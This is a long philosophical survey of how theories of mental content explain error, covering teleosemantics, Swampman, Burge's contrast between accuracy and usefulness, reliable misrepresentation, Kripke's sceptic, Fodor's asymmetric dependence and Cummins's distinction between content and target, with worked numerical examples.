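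- Natural selection, learning from feedback or a contribution to the organism's own survival has stabilised the production of this outcome. Deliberate design can take the place of such a history.

An internal state represents a condition it correlates with if that correlation directly explains how the system performs its task function. The task function determines what counts as success or failure, and correct representations explain the system's successes while incorrect ones explain its failures.

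Shea illustrates this with a simple machine that moves along a line and recharges its battery at one point on it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the charger is at 10 metres. One internal quantity, r, normally equals the machine's position in metres, and another, t, stays at 10. The machine calculates

δ = t − r

and moves forwards if δ is positive, backwards if it is negative, and stops if it is zero. Starting from 4 metres, it moves forwards until r is 10 and then recharges. Now suppose that a fault adds 2 to r. The machine stops at 8 metres, where r is already 10, and its battery runs down. The quantity r misrepresented the machine's position, and this explains why it never reached the charger. One could insist that r correctly registered "position plus any added error", but it was the match between r and the position alone that took the machine to its charger in the past.

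Shea takes the frog's task to be catching prey, an outcome that natural selection stabilised because the prey was nutritious. He rules out "little black thing" as a description of the task because an object's being small and black doesn't help the frog survive. Snapping at a pellet therefore counts as an error. The task alone doesn't determine whether the frog's representation means "fly", "flying nutritious object" or "object worth eating".

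It is less clear that the bacterium has a task at all. A bacterium that steers only by its magnets resembles a plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes, and by the same standard the plant does not produce that outcome robustly. If the bacterium's behaviour is robust enough, its task is to reach water with little oxygen, because natural selection stabilised that outcome, and when it follows the bar magnet it misrepresents where that water is. If not, the bacterium represents nothing and so cannot misrepresent anything.

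### Faulty mechanisms and uncooperative environments

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding distinguishes two sources of incorrect representation. The mechanism that produces the state may malfunction, as when a damaged frog snaps at its own leg, or it may work normally in an "uncooperative" environment, as when a healthy frog snaps at a pellet. For a neural network, an uncooperative environment would be a shift in the kind of inputs it receives.

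The choice of content largely determines whether the second source produces errors at all. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the frog's state occurs 100 times:

| What is in front of the frog | Occurrences | Error if the content is "food"? | Error if the content is "small, dark, moving thing"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An insect it can eat | 70 | No | No |
| A small, dark, moving thing it cannot eat | 25 | Yes | No |
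| No such thing (a nerve has misfired) | 5 | Yes | Yes |

Millikan and Shea would count 30 errors, and Neander would count five. The other 25 are all cases in which a healthy mechanism responded to an inedible speck. Neander jokingly called theories that favour contents like "food" high church and theories that favour contents like "small, dark, moving thing" low church. According to Harding, low-church theorists usually deny that uncooperative environments produce misrepresentation.

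According to Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, Neander argues for this on the grounds that it seems strange to say the frog has made an error when its visual system is working exactly as designed. She accepts that people often misrepresent things without malfunctioning. But people learn and infer, and a sound method of inference can lead to a false conclusion, whereas the frog's response is hard-wired.

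This argument is weaker than it looks. A sperm that never reaches an egg has not performed its function, though usually nothing is wrong with it. If bad luck can keep something from performing its function, we should not be surprised that bad luck can also cause errors. Neander's theory also seems to allow some errors of this kind. In certain colour-contrast illusions, a patch that isn't red looks red to a person with normal eyesight. The person's visual state has the function of responding to red, so it is false, although no part of the visual system has broken down.

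Baker and colleagues describe a similar case, in which someone who has just put on prism glasses that flip the image reaches to the left for an object on the right. The visual states still carry as much information about the object as before, but they now misdirect the hand. If their function is to guide the hand, they misrepresent the object, even though the eyes and brain are undamaged.

Mistaking a cow for a horse at night is also a case of an uncooperative environment, because the poor light causes the error. Millikan and Shea can say that the person's visual state is wrong, as long as the person has that kind of state because it helped in dealing with horses. Someone who follows Neander might instead say that the visual state correctly represents a large, four-legged shape, and that the mistake is in the later judgement that the shape is a horse.

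### Fly, food or black speck

One objection to teleosemantics is that these disagreements have no right answer, because the history of selection fits several contents equally well. Fodor imagined a habitat where all flies, and only flies, are small, dark, moving things. He concluded that natural selection could not favour frogs for detecting flies rather than small, dark, moving things, because a frog that catches one always catches the other. Shea replies that selection is a causal process, and causal explanations can distinguish between properties that always occur together, such as the nutrients in a fly that keep the frog alive and the fly's colour, which does not.

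This is a good reply to the argument from coincidence, but a related problem remains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry illustrates it with Neander's example of a population of antelopes that acquires a new form of haemoglobin. The haemoglobin increased their oxygen uptake, which let them move to higher ground, where they found richer pasture and so had more offspring. Each of these effects helped the new form spread, so each is a candidate for its function. Similarly, the frog's visual system responded to specks, which helped the frog catch flies, which gave it food.

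Bergman cites Manolo Martínez's observation that the content "small, dark, moving thing" maximises the chance of being right, while "food" maximises the benefit of being right. In the invented figures above, "small, dark, moving thing" makes 95% of the occurrences true, and "food" makes only 70% true. But a true occurrence is more beneficial if the content is "food", because something edible is always present, whereas only 70 of the 95 small, dark, moving things were edible. The frog's evolutionary history supports both contents.

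Millikan's and Neander's theories also both have trouble assigning the content they are meant to assign. Neander applied Millikan's method to male hoverflies, which chase females. The chases that left descendants were those after females that were fertile and lived long enough to lay eggs, so on this method a male misrepresents if he chases a female that a bat is about to eat. Millikan replied that a state can only have such a specific content if the producer is sensitive to some sign of it, and that there is no such sign. Martínez disputes this. The reply also makes content depend on what the producer can detect, which brings Millikan closer to Neander. Neander needs her second condition to rule out patterns of light on the retina as the content.

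Paul Pietroski invented a creature, the kimu, to show how far the contents that Millikan's theory assigns to an animal's states can differ from what the animal seems to perceive. A mutation enables some kimu to respond to red, and they enjoy the sight so much that they climb the nearest hill every morning to see the sunrise or red flowers. This happens to keep them away from predators called snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn, so the mutation spreads. On Millikan's account, the state that red triggers represents an absence of snorf. But if someone planted a red flag among the snorf, the kimu would join them, and they might not recognise a snorf even up close. Pietroski finds it more natural to say that the kimu see red, as Neander's account implies. Millikan accepts the consequence, and Carolyn Price defends it by arguing that avoiding predators is a better reason for climbing a hill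 than wanting to see red.

Shea gives little weight to intuitions about such cases and asks which contents help to explain behaviour. This is a better test, but it may not select a single content. Neander argues that vision scientists need the frog's state to represent visible features, because standard theories hold that the visual system computes these first. But "food" is more useful for explaining why frogs thrive in ponds and starve in a tank of pellets.

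Bergman recommends accepting the indeterminacy. Philosophers cannot agree even on which content a good theory should assign to the frog's state, and he thinks the best explanation is that there is no fact of the matter. He compares this to the vagueness of the word "bald", which is still meaningful. On his view, the frog can still be definitely wrong. If its state occurs when nothing is there, the state is false on every candidate content. If the frog snaps at a pellet, the state is false on some candidates and true on others, so it would be neither clearly an error nor clearly correct. Bergman does not think the problem extends to human beliefs, because they enter into inferences. A person can conclude that a black speck is not a fly, which a frog presumably cannot do.

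### Swampman

The other main objection is to the theory's reliance on history. In 1987, the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that a chance collision of particles produces an exact physical duplicate of him, known as Swampman. Swampman behaves as Davidson would, and Davidson's friends notice no difference. But Swampman has no ancestors and has never learned anything. On the etiological theory, his organs therefore have no functions, so according to standard teleosemantics his brain states have no contents. On this view, if he looked at a dark field and said there was a horse there, he would be neither right nor wrong.

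Many people find it incredible that Swampman would have no thoughts. Neander replied that in nature anything as intricate as an eye is the product of selection, so we habitually credit Swampman's eyes with a function and his thoughts with content. She and Millikan also compared content to water. There could not be water without H₂O, though in 1700 it was natural to think there could, and it may be equally mistaken to think there could be thoughts without the right history. Consciousness makes these replies harder to accept. If Swampman has a sensation of red, it presumably seems to him that something is red, and that looks like a state with content. Some teleosemanticists respond that he would have no sensations, and others that he could have sensations without content.

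Papineau replies instead that teleosemantics is a claim about what thoughts are in the actual world, where there are no Swampmen, so it would not matter if a merely possible creature had thoughts without a history of selection. Critics object that a theory which aims to reduce content to selection cannot allow even the possibility of content without selection.

One could also give up the historical theory of functions. Bence Nanay, for example, proposes that a trait has a function if performing it would contribute to the organism's fitness. On this view, Swampman's traits could have functions immediately. Shea argues that theories of this kind allow too many functions, since almost anything might help an organism in some circumstances. He adds that a benefit that has not yet occurred cannot explain why a system behaves as it does now.

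His own account requires less history than Millikan's. He imagines two monkeys that appear by chance in a swamp. One reaches for any grape it sees, and the other reaches 15 degrees to the right of it. At first there is no reason to say that either is making a mistake, because neither has a history that favours one way of reaching over the other. After a while, eating grapes has kept the first monkey alive and reinforced its way of reaching. If its arm then begins to miss, it is failing at something. Similarly, Swampman would soon acquire representations that could be wrong. It is still odd that he has none at the start, but this is much easier to accept than the view that he could live and learn for fifty years without ever making a mistake.

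As Landau and Keren point out, language models did not evolve biologically, so a theory based only on evolution would have difficulty assigning content to their states. A theory that also admits learning could do so, provided that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, is the right kind of learning. But suppose that two networks have exactly the same weights, one through training and the other by chance. Every input would produce the same activations in both, so no experiment on their activations could tell them apart. Yet on a historical theory, only the trained network could misrepresent its input, at least until the other had a history of its own.

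## Whether a standard of usefulness is a standard of accuracy

Teleosemantic theories derive a standard of correctness from whatever helped a creature or its ancestors. But a false state can help as much as a true one, and an accurate state may not help at all. Tyler Burge argues in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) that biological functions therefore cannot explain what makes a representation correct. His central claim, quoted in Graham's *The Function of Perception* (2014), is that "accuracy is not in itself a practical value". A biological function is a contribution to survival and reproduction, so it sets a practical standard, whereas accuracy is a relation between a state and what it is about.

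Burge accepts that accurate perception usually helps animals. But suppose a rabbit enters a certain state whenever a fox is near. If the rabbit does nothing, the match between its state and the fox's presence doesn't help it. The benefit comes from running away, so Burge holds that natural selection favoured the state for starting the flight, and that this is the state's biological function.

He also imagines an animal whose predator alarm often goes off for no reason. Each false alarm makes the animal run, and the exercise makes it faster when a predator does come. Burge says that a false alarm here involves no failure of biological function, although the animal has misrepresented its surroundings. Vicente, in *Burge on representation and biological function*, sets out the reasoning roughly as follows:

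1. Something that a state does is a biological function of that state if and only if natural selection favoured the state for doing it.
2. Natural selection favoured these states for what they cause, such as flight, and not for representing accurately.
3. Representing accurately is therefore not a biological function of these states.

Burge still thinks that perceptual states have their own standard, accuracy, which applies to them whether or not anyone accepts it. In an interview, *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation* (Burge and Muñoz-Suárez 2014), he says that the job of such states is "to get something right, not to get something done". He sees no need to derive the standard from anything more basic, because vision science already uses it in rigorous explanations of perception and illusion. Vicente is not satisfied with this, because how far the sciences are unified is an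 open question, and one way to investigate it is to try to show that representational properties are biological.

### Registering a stimulus and perceiving an object

Burge also objects that theories based on function find representations in too many places. Human skin, for example, has the function of carrying information about temperature. Burge calls this registration, and he agrees that biology can fully explain it. But bacteria and plants register things too, and he denies that they perceive anything.

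What perception adds, on his account, is constancy. Burge describes perceptual constancies as capacities to represent something that stays the same in the environment while the stimulation of the senses varies. Size is a simple example. A deer one metre tall takes up an angle of about 0.1 radians at the eye from 10 metres away, and about 0.05 radians from 20 metres. For small angles, the height of an object is roughly

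height = distance × angle

so a visual system with other clues to the distance can arrive at the same height both times (10 × 0.1 = 1 and 20 × 0.05 = 1). It has gone from a pattern of light at the eye to a property of the deer. Burge calls the principles behind such steps formation laws.

A system like this can be wrong in a way that matters for explanation. If fog makes the deer at 10 metres look 20 metres away, the system calculates 20 × 0.1, and the deer looks two metres tall. The eye has registered the angle correctly, but the system is wrong about the deer. *Burge on Perception and the Disjunction Problem* (2015) counts a perception of an object as accurate if that object caused it and has the properties the perception attributes to it.

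Suppose an animal runs whenever anything fills more than 0.1 radians of its view. It reacts to a nearby mouse and a distant elephant alike, and a full account of its behaviour needs only the angle and the response. Adding that its state is accurate only if something large is near would explain nothing further. *Decoupling Accuracy from Fitness* (de Sá Pereira, 2023) quotes Burge's verdict that invoking accuracy conditions in such cases "gains no empirical traction". On Burge's view, the bacterium that steers by its magnets likewise represents neither oxygen nor the magnetic field, so it makes no mistake even if a bar magnet leads it to its death.

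This seems right about the bacterium, but it doesn't show that accuracy lies outside biology. As Vicente points out, a system that works by formation laws may differ greatly from a simple sensor and still owe its standard of correctness to natural selection. Others doubt that Burge draws the line in the right place. Morgan, in *Mindless accuracy*, argues that Burge's own theory covers mindless systems such as plants, because they too have states with accuracy conditions. De Sá Pereira notes that Block, who agrees with Burge on most of these matters, doubts that genuine perception involves constancies.

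### An alarm that is nearly always false

Burge's contrast between accuracy and usefulness is easier to assess with numbers. Suppose an animal often hears a rustle in the grass, and a predator is there 2% of the time. Fleeing always works but lowers the animal's fitness by 1 unit, while being caught lowers it by 100.

Suppose that predators cause two of every 100 rustles an animal hears, and that the animal loses 100 units of fitness if it stays put when there is a predator and 1 unit each time it flees. Over 100 rustles, an animal that always stays put loses 200 units, while one that always flees loses 100. Suppose also that each animal has a state that represents a predator as present when it flees and as absent when it stays put. Natural selection would then favour the animal that always flees, even though its state is accurate for only two of the 100 rustles and the other animal's is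 accurate for 98.

However, this result depends on the alarm having the content "predator". The alarm is correct every time if it represents only that there is enough risk to flee, which given these stakes means a chance above 1%, or if it represents that there is a sound nearby. To tell these two contents apart, suppose some of the animals end up on an island where only one rustle in 1,000 comes from a predator, and they keep fleeing as before.

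| Content of the alarm | False alarms per 1,000 rustles at home | False alarms per 1,000 rustles on the island |
|---|---|---|
| There is a predator | 980 | 999 |
| There is enough risk to flee | 0 | 1,000 |
| There is a sound nearby | 0 | 0 |

The animal behaves the same way in every row and loses as much by it, yet it is almost always mistaken under one choice of content and never mistaken under another. At home, the content "enough risk to flee" removes Burge's mismatch, because the alarm is correct exactly when fleeing is the better policy. But it does so by making the practical standard part of the content, so Burge could fairly reply that such an alarm is accurate only in the sense that it is useful.

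Vicente thinks that Burge has not justified using the content "danger" in his own example. On Burge's theory, formation laws produce the contents of perception, and Burge gives no example of a formation law that produces "danger". The drawback of "sound nearby" is that an animal that flees from sounds will also flee from a passing shadow or a sudden change of colour, and a list of triggers doesn't explain what these responses have in common. Perhaps the animal represents a sudden change in its surroundings. Vicente concedes that the alarm might sometimes go off without any sudden change and still benefit the animal, so this content doesn't rule out useful errors either. The content "enough risk to flee" doesn't rule them out. On the island, one flight in 1,000 saves the animal from a real predator, but the alarm is false even then, because the risk at each rustle was too low to justify fleeing.

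Theories of function differ on what an animal represents when it hears a rustle and flees. On Millikan's method, the content is "predator", because fleeing helped only when there was one. In *Teleosemantics*, the content depends on when fleeing is appropriate. It is again "predator" if fleeing is appropriate when it saves the animal on that occasion, but "high enough risk of a predator" if fleeing is appropriate when it is the best policy for an animal that can hear only a rustle.

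### Wrong in the same way every time

The alarm in this example is at least true twice in 100 times, and a follower of Millikan can say that those two occasions fixed its content. A state that was useful but never true would be harder to accommodate. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, argues that some of our own states might be like this. She says that a representation reliably misrepresents a property if it meets three conditions:

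- Some perceptions or beliefs that involve it represent objects as having the property.
- Most or all of those objects don't have the property.
- The representation does or would get things wrong in the same way whenever the circumstances are of the same type.

Her main illustration is colour. Some philosophers think that objects don't have the simple colours we seem to see, and only have surfaces that reflect light in complicated ways. If they are right, everyone who sees a tomato as red is mistaken. But a person who always sees a certain car as red can still find it in a car park, because finding it only requires the mistake to be the same each time. The same could be true of taste. If nothing is really sweet or bitter, people can still use the two sensations to tell sugary things from things that may be poisonous, as long as each kind of thing consistently produces the same sensation.

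Colour raises a problem beyond the disjunction problem. Teleosemanticists can call the horse-state false when a cow causes it, because horses were present when the state proved useful. But if nothing is red, nothing red was present when seeing red helped anyone. The surfaces that were present reflected light in a certain way, so on a teleosemantic theory the state represents that kind of surface and is correct.

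Mendelovici grants that such a theory can allow for reliable error if circumstances change, as they did for the animals on the island. For colour experience to be an error of this kind, our ancestors' surroundings would have had to contain real colours that have since disappeared. Even then the error would not last, because the state would still be useful and later generations would inherit it with a new content. She calls cases of reliable error without a change in circumstances "clean", and argues that teleosemantics cannot allow for them.

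She argues in this paper that a theory of content shouldn't rule out clean cases in advance, though she does not claim that there are any. If teleosemantics were true, one could infer that some things are red just from the facts that people see things as red and that doing so is useful. Artiga (2013), in *Reliable misrepresentation and teleosemantics*, replies that the theory can accommodate most cases of reliable misrepresentation, that excluding the rest does no harm, and that teleosemanticists need not take a problematic side in the dispute over whether colours exist. Mendelovici (2016), in *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation*, says that she and Artiga now agree that teleosemantics excludes clean cases but disagree about whether this counts against it.

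Much depends on whether there could be evidence for such an error. Mendelovici's best example is heaviness. People can recognise a dictionary in a dark room by its weight, but they may also infer that it would be hard to lift on the Moon. That inference is wrong, since a dictionary with a mass of 3 kilograms weighs about 29 newtons on Earth and about 5 on the Moon. She suggests that people perceive heaviness as a property the dictionary has in itself, when their sense of it tracks a relation between the dictionary and the Earth. This would explain both why the recognition succeeds and why the inference fails. The chapter *More about Error* calls an error "forced" if a system cannot avoid it because of what its scheme of representation can express, and the error about heaviness might be of this kind. If our sense of weight can only assign a single heaviness to each object, it cannot represent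 that the object would be lighter elsewhere.

Another explanation fits the same facts. Perhaps people correctly perceive how hard the book is to lift here, and their mistake is a separate belief that it is equally hard to lift everywhere. Mendelovici acknowledges that there are alternatives. Choosing between them requires evidence about the perception's content that doesn't come from how useful the perception is, and she suggests introspection, behaviour and data about the brain.

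The possibility of reliable misrepresentation supports Burge's claim that usefulness and accuracy are different standards, but it is unclear whether he would accept her example. In the interview, he says that what people see things as depends on patterns of interaction with the environment. So if people are normally in a certain state when they deal with red things, they see those things as red. A theory of this kind makes it hard for everyone to be wrong about red all the time.

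### Whether accuracy can itself be a function

Graham accepts that natural selection does not favour accuracy for its own sake, but he denies that this prevents accuracy from being a biological function. On his reading, Burge assumes that something is a function only if it contributes to fitness in itself. By that standard, hardly anything would qualify except feeding, fleeing, fighting and reproducing. The heart would not have the function of pumping blood, because pumping a fluid has no benefit unless a body needs it.

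Graham compares accurate perception to a polar bear's fur. Matching the colour of snow helps the bear eat by hiding it from its prey, so matching the snow is one of the fur's functions, even though it is not good for the bear in itself. Accurate perceptions match the environment in their own way, and a creature that relies on them is more likely to find food and less likely to walk off a cliff. Graham concludes that producing accurate perceptions is a function of perceptual systems.

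He gives a similar answer about the animal that benefits from the exercise. Its alarm may have two functions, to make the animal run and to represent danger, and a false alarm fulfils only the first. If accuracy played no part, it would not matter where the animal took the danger to be, and it might run straight into the predator. The figures for the rustle support his answer. All the benefit of fleeing comes from the two true alarms in 100, and an animal that could tell predators from other rustles would lose only 2 units instead of 100. Natural selection would favour that animal, unless its better hearing or eyesight used up more than it saved.

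This refutes the claim that accuracy cannot be a biological function, but it doesn't explain what accuracy is. We can say what it is for fur to match snow without mentioning natural selection, and then ask whether selection favoured the match. Likewise, we have to know what a state represents before we can ask whether selection favoured its being accurate. In the rustle example, selection favours true alarms on one choice of content and false alarms on another. In a related dispute about perception in general, Hoffman, Singh and Prakash argue that evolution did not select perception for truth, and Cohen (2015), in *Perceptual representation, veridicality, and the interface theory of perception*, replies that they have misunderstood what truth in perception is.

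Graham acknowledges the limits of his reply. He imagines an animal whose ancestors gradually lost the ability to move. It has no predators, feeds like a plant and reproduces without a mate, but it can still see. Its perceptions no longer contribute to its fitness, so they have no biological function, yet they can be accurate or inaccurate. Someone who derives content from function, and who thinks that traits lose their functions when they stop contributing to fitness, would have to say that this animal's perceptions no longer represent anything. Graham does not draw that conclusion, and he leaves open whether content reduces to function, the question Burge cared about most.

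In his reply, Vicente draws on Dretske's later theory, in which natural selection gives a state two functions at once. Suppose a state tends to occur when there is a sudden change nearby, and it comes to trigger flight. If the state spreads because flight helps, it acquires the functions of causing flight and of indicating sudden changes. It can then succeed at one and fail at the other. A false alarm that happens to do the animal good still fails to indicate a sudden change, so the fact that a state can be useful but inaccurate on a given occasion does not show that accuracy is independent of biology. Vicente adds that Burge needs something like this himself. A simple sensor can also fail to indicate what it should while its effects remain useful, and Burge agrees that biology can explain what a sensor has the function of registering.

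Vicente's view requires a change to the theory of functions. Indicating a sudden change is not an effect of the state, so Vicente accepts that he must reject the first step of Burge's argument, that every biological function is a selected effect. He also needs a rule for choosing which of the conditions that accompanied the state in the past is the one it has the function of indicating. A rustle accompanied the alarm every time, and a predator accompanied it in one case out of 50. On Millikan's theory, the alarm has the function of indicating the predator. On Dretske's, it has the function of indicating the rustle, so the animal makes no mistake when it flees from a rustle caused by the wind.

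De Sá Pereira replies differently, accepting Burge's distinction between registering and perceiving. As a tiger stalks a deer from 40 metres away to 10, the angle the deer takes up at the tiger's eye quadruples, and the light and background change too. In every successful hunt, the tiger's perceptions matched the deer's actual size and position, though no single pattern of stimulation was common to all these hunts. The match therefore helps to explain why tigers with such eyes and brains survived. De Sá Pereira notes that a tiger catches its prey only about once in five attempts, and in many of the failures it may have seen the deer perfectly well. Accuracy can therefore contribute to success over many hunts without guaranteeing it in any one.

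Burge can still say, as he does in the interview, that perception yields a practical capacity only in combination with action. But function theorists don't need every accurate perception to lead to success. They need accuracy about the deer to explain the tiger's past successes better than any rival description, and it seems to. This test helps less with the animal that only ever runs from a rustle, because "predator" and "enough risk to flee" explain its survival equally well. If that animal also ran away from where the sound came from and avoided the spot for the rest of the day, "predator over there" would explain successes that "enough risk to flee" would not.

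## Accounts of error that appeal to no norm

Function theorists explain the tiger's mistakes about the deer by saying what the tiger's perceptions are for. That explanation would be unnecessary if a state could be false without failing at anything it is supposed to do. Some philosophers think a state can be false in this way, and a few have tried to explain error using only causes, structure or probabilities. Many of their opponents draw on an argument first made about arithmetic.

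### Kripke's sceptic

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke imagines that he has never added a number as large as 57 and now has to work out 68 + 57. He answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" he has always meant a different function, "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If so, he should have answered 5. His past sums fit both functions, so they don't show which one he meant.

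One reply is that he was disposed to answer 125 all along. But people are also disposed to make mistakes. Someone who tends to forget to carry will answer 115, and the function that fits this person's dispositions makes 115 the right answer. This is the disjunction problem again, applied to sums instead of horses and cows. Kripke also objects that dispositions determine only what people will answer, whereas what they mean by "plus" should determine what they ought to answer.

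Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss, who reject the idea that meaning involves an "ought", note in their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the subject that the problem of error has little to do with prescriptions. It requires only that a theory allow what speakers do to differ from what is correct. They add that even if someone finds a plausible rule for reading meanings off dispositions, and the rule counts 115 as a mistake, the sceptic can ask why this is the right rule when another would assign quus to the same dispositions. A theory of error therefore has to defend its rule as well as the facts it applies the rule to.

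### Looking for the "ought"

Paul Boghossian turned Kripke's second complaint into the simple argument, which infers how speakers ought to use a word from how it is correct to use it. That obligation is surprisingly hard to state. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Hattiangadi objected that if speakers ought to apply "green" to a thing if and only if it is green, they ought to apply it to every green thing, which nobody can do. Daniel Whiting proposed a weaker rule, that speakers ought to apply "green" to a thing only if it is green. But Hattiangadi and Krister Bykvist pointed out that this rule forbids nothing. It implies that speakers are not obliged to call a red tomato green, but they could still be free to do so. Whiting then replaced "ought" with "may", so that speakers may call a thing green if and only if it is green. This rule forbids calling the tomato green without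 requiring speakers to call every green thing green.

This seems the best version, but it doesn't explain why the meaning of a word should forbid anything. If neither the speaker nor the listener cares whether the remark about the tomato is true, Hattiangadi sees no obligation, while Whiting sees a breach, though not a very serious one.

Glüer and Wikforss argue that the same uses of "green" are correct whether or not "correct" carries an "ought". Defenders of the "ought" therefore have to identify something that a theory of meaning could not explain without it. In the case of the cow at night, the mismatch between the content and what is in the field seems to be enough to explain the error.

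Boghossian has also argued from the nature of belief that content is normative. He holds that belief, by its nature, is such that one ought to believe something only if it is true, and that nobody could understand what a content is without understanding the part contents play in belief. Glüer and Wikforss object that such a norm can't guide anyone. To follow it, a person who is unsure whether an animal is a horse would first have to settle whether it is, and would then already have the belief.

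Papineau (1999) accepts that there are many truths about how people ought to judge, but derives all of them from moral or personal values. On this view, an engineer ought to avoid false beliefs about a bridge because people will drive over it, but no such reason applies to false beliefs about the number of leaves on a tree. Papineau (2013), in *There Are No Norms of Belief*, allows that aesthetic value might be another source. Frost (2012), in *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises*, disagrees and argues that capacities for making mistakes have norms built into them.

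Benjamin Jarvis's reply, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a better argument for norms. He holds that a map, such as the map that puts a river in the wrong place, represents the land correctly or incorrectly only because someone designed it to represent the land. A coffee stain with the same outline as the river on that map would not be an error. Jarvis's norm applies to the map and not to a person, so it doesn't matter whether anyone can comply with it.

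On this view, the norm helps to determine the content, whereas Boghossian's "ought" was supposed to follow from a content that a word or belief already had. Norms that determine content should not be ones that thinkers must follow, because following a norm seems to require an intention or some other state with a content. A further norm would then have to determine that state's content, and so on without end. The norms would have to hold whatever the thinker's attitudes are, as functions do.

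### Dretske on falsity and history

In an essay published in 2000, Dretske examined an argument that links norms to the history of minds:

1. There is a way that mental states are supposed to be.
2. Only a process such as natural selection or learning can create a difference between how a thing is and how it is supposed to be.
3. So a thing that came together by accident has no beliefs or experiences until it has acquired a suitable history.

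On this view, a mind needs a history, just as a fossil does. A stone that formed by chance in the exact shape of an ammonite would not be a fossil. Dretske accepted the conclusion but did not find the arguments for it entirely convincing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists him among the philosophers who hold that a false statement need not break any semantic rule, and among those who deny that the nature of belief requires people to believe what is true.

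A false belief need not breach any duty, but it must have content to be false. Dretske holds that this content comes from a function, and that only a history can give something a function. If a fuel gauge reads "full" when the tank is empty, the gauge's function explains why the reading is about petrol, while the driver's plans explain why the error is bad.

Dretske's theory avoids norms in the sense of duties, but it still relies on functions, which are descriptive norms. Fodor wanted a theory of error that avoided functions too.

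### Fodor: one cause depends on another

Fodor set out his theory in *Psychosemantics* (1987) and *A Theory of Content* (1990). Let HORSE be the mental symbol whose content we want to explain. Horses cause it, and so do cows at night, but Fodor noticed that cows cause it only because horses do, while horses do not cause it because cows do. In simplified form, HORSE means horse if:

- It is a law that horses cause HORSE.
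- Other things sometimes cause HORSE too.
- For each of these other things, if horses did not cause HORSE, that thing would not cause it either, but if that thing did not cause HORSE, horses still would.

The dependence has to hold now, however the person learned to recognise horses, so Fodor doesn't need a point at which learning stops. For the cow at night, he needs two counterfactuals to be true. If the person did not respond to horses with HORSE, a cow in the dark would not produce it either. And if the person could tell the two animals apart in the dark, cows would stop producing HORSE but horses would still produce it. HORSE then means "horse" rather than "horse or cow at night", because its link with horses would survive without its link with cows, and so the cow causes a mistake. Fodor doesn't appeal to what HORSE is for or where it came from, so even Swampman could make mistakes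 from his first moment.

The result depends, however, on how we imagine the links breaking:

| Imagined change | Do horses cause HORSE? | Do cows at night cause HORSE? |
|---|---|---|
| The person stops responding to anything that looks like a horse | No | No |
| The person learns to tell the two animals apart in the dark | Yes | No |
| Horses come to look like giraffes | No | Yes |

The first two changes give Fodor the asymmetry he wants, but the third does not, because a cow in the dark still looks as horses used to look. He could exclude the third change by holding the animals' appearance fixed and varying only the person's responses, which is a reasonable restriction and involves no norm. But the third change also shows that the look of a horse would still cause HORSE after horses no longer did. If the person could recognise horses only by that look, the link with horses would depend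 on the link with the look. HORSE would then mean "thing that looks like a horse" and would apply correctly to the cow in the dark.

Fodor replies that people have indefinitely many ways of recognising horses. They may hear a neigh, see hoofprints or read a sign outside a stable. The link with horses would survive the loss of any one of these, so it depends on none of them in particular. This reply may be enough for people, but a frog has far fewer ways of detecting flies. Fodor accepted that the frog's state is about small black things, so a pellet causes no error.

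Critics have asked Fodor what explains the asymmetry. The natural explanation for why cows at night cause HORSE is that the person takes them for horses, but taking something for a horse is what the theory was meant to explain. Fodor answered that his conditions mention only causes and laws, and that it doesn't matter which mechanisms maintain the links. He is right that the conditions contain no semantic terms, but they might hold only because HORSE already means horse. In that case, they would reliably indicate its content without explaining why it has that content.

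A function can also enter through the choice of counterfactuals. Suppose a vending machine accepts coins and also metal discs of about the same size. The discs seem to work only because coins do. This fits Fodor's pattern, since the discs would fail if the machine stopped taking coins, but the owner could fit a better detector that rejects discs and still takes coins. However, a mechanic could also fit a detector that takes the discs and rejects coins. That change seems more far-fetched because the machine is for taking coins, so the asymmetry comes from the machine's purpose.

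A cow seen at night is a better case for Fodor. It causes HORSE by only one of the routes that horses use, a dim four-legged shape. If that route were blocked, horses seen by day would still cause HORSE, but blocking every route from horses would also stop the cow from causing it. This overlap explains the asymmetry without appealing to a norm or assuming what HORSE means. The explanation would not work for a perfect imitation of a horse that used all the same routes. Kripke's sceptic could also ask why HORSE should mean only the thing on which the other links depend, and not also everything that depends on it.

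### Cummins: content and target

Robert Cummins thinks theories like Fodor's are wrong about where error arises. In *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes* (1996), he distinguishes what a representation means from what a system applies it to, which he calls its target. An error is a mismatch between the two. For instance, someone who uses a street plan of Paris to get around Rome makes a mistake, but the plan itself isn't wrong, because it still shows Paris.

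Chess programs fit this account well. Suppose a program stores the current position in a grid of 64 squares, and a fault leaves the bishop on c4 in the grid after the bishop has moved to b3 on the board. The grid's content is a position with the bishop on c4, and its target is the position now on the board. If the program had used the same grid to record the position before the move, there would have been no error.

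The person at the window applies a representation of a horse to a cow in the field. Using the representation on a dark night doesn't change its content, so we have no reason to widen that content to "horse or cow at night". Cummins sees this as an advantage over theories that derive content from use, which have trouble distinguishing misuse of a representation from a change in its content.

He therefore needs another source of content, and he proposes structure. The grid represents a chess position because its squares and their contents correspond to the squares and pieces on the board. It also shares this structure with other things, perhaps a seating plan for 64 people, but this is only a minor problem because the target determines which of them the grid has to match. Structure is less helpful for a frog's state that simply occurs or doesn't, because such a state has almost no structure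 and would match far too many things.

According to Cummins, the position now on the board is the grid's target because part of the program has the function of representing that position. He calls such a part an intender, though it need not have intentions in the ordinary sense. His account relies on a standard, since the faulty grid would be accurate if that part's function were to record where the pieces stood one move ago.

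Whether this standard amounts to a norm depends on the theory of functions. In 1975, Cummins proposed a theory that requires neither natural selection nor design, on which the function of a part is what it contributes to some capacity of the whole system. Storing the current position contributes to the program's ability to play chess, so that is the intender's function. But if the fault is permanent, the intender no longer makes this contribution, and it is unclear why the current position is still its target. Defining the function as what the intender contributes when the program plays well would solve this problem, but it introduces a standard for the whole program. Taking the function from the programmer's design would also solve it, and the grid's target would then come from its history, as a teleosemanticist would expect. Cummins's account of content uses no norms, but his account of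 error still needs at least a descriptive norm.

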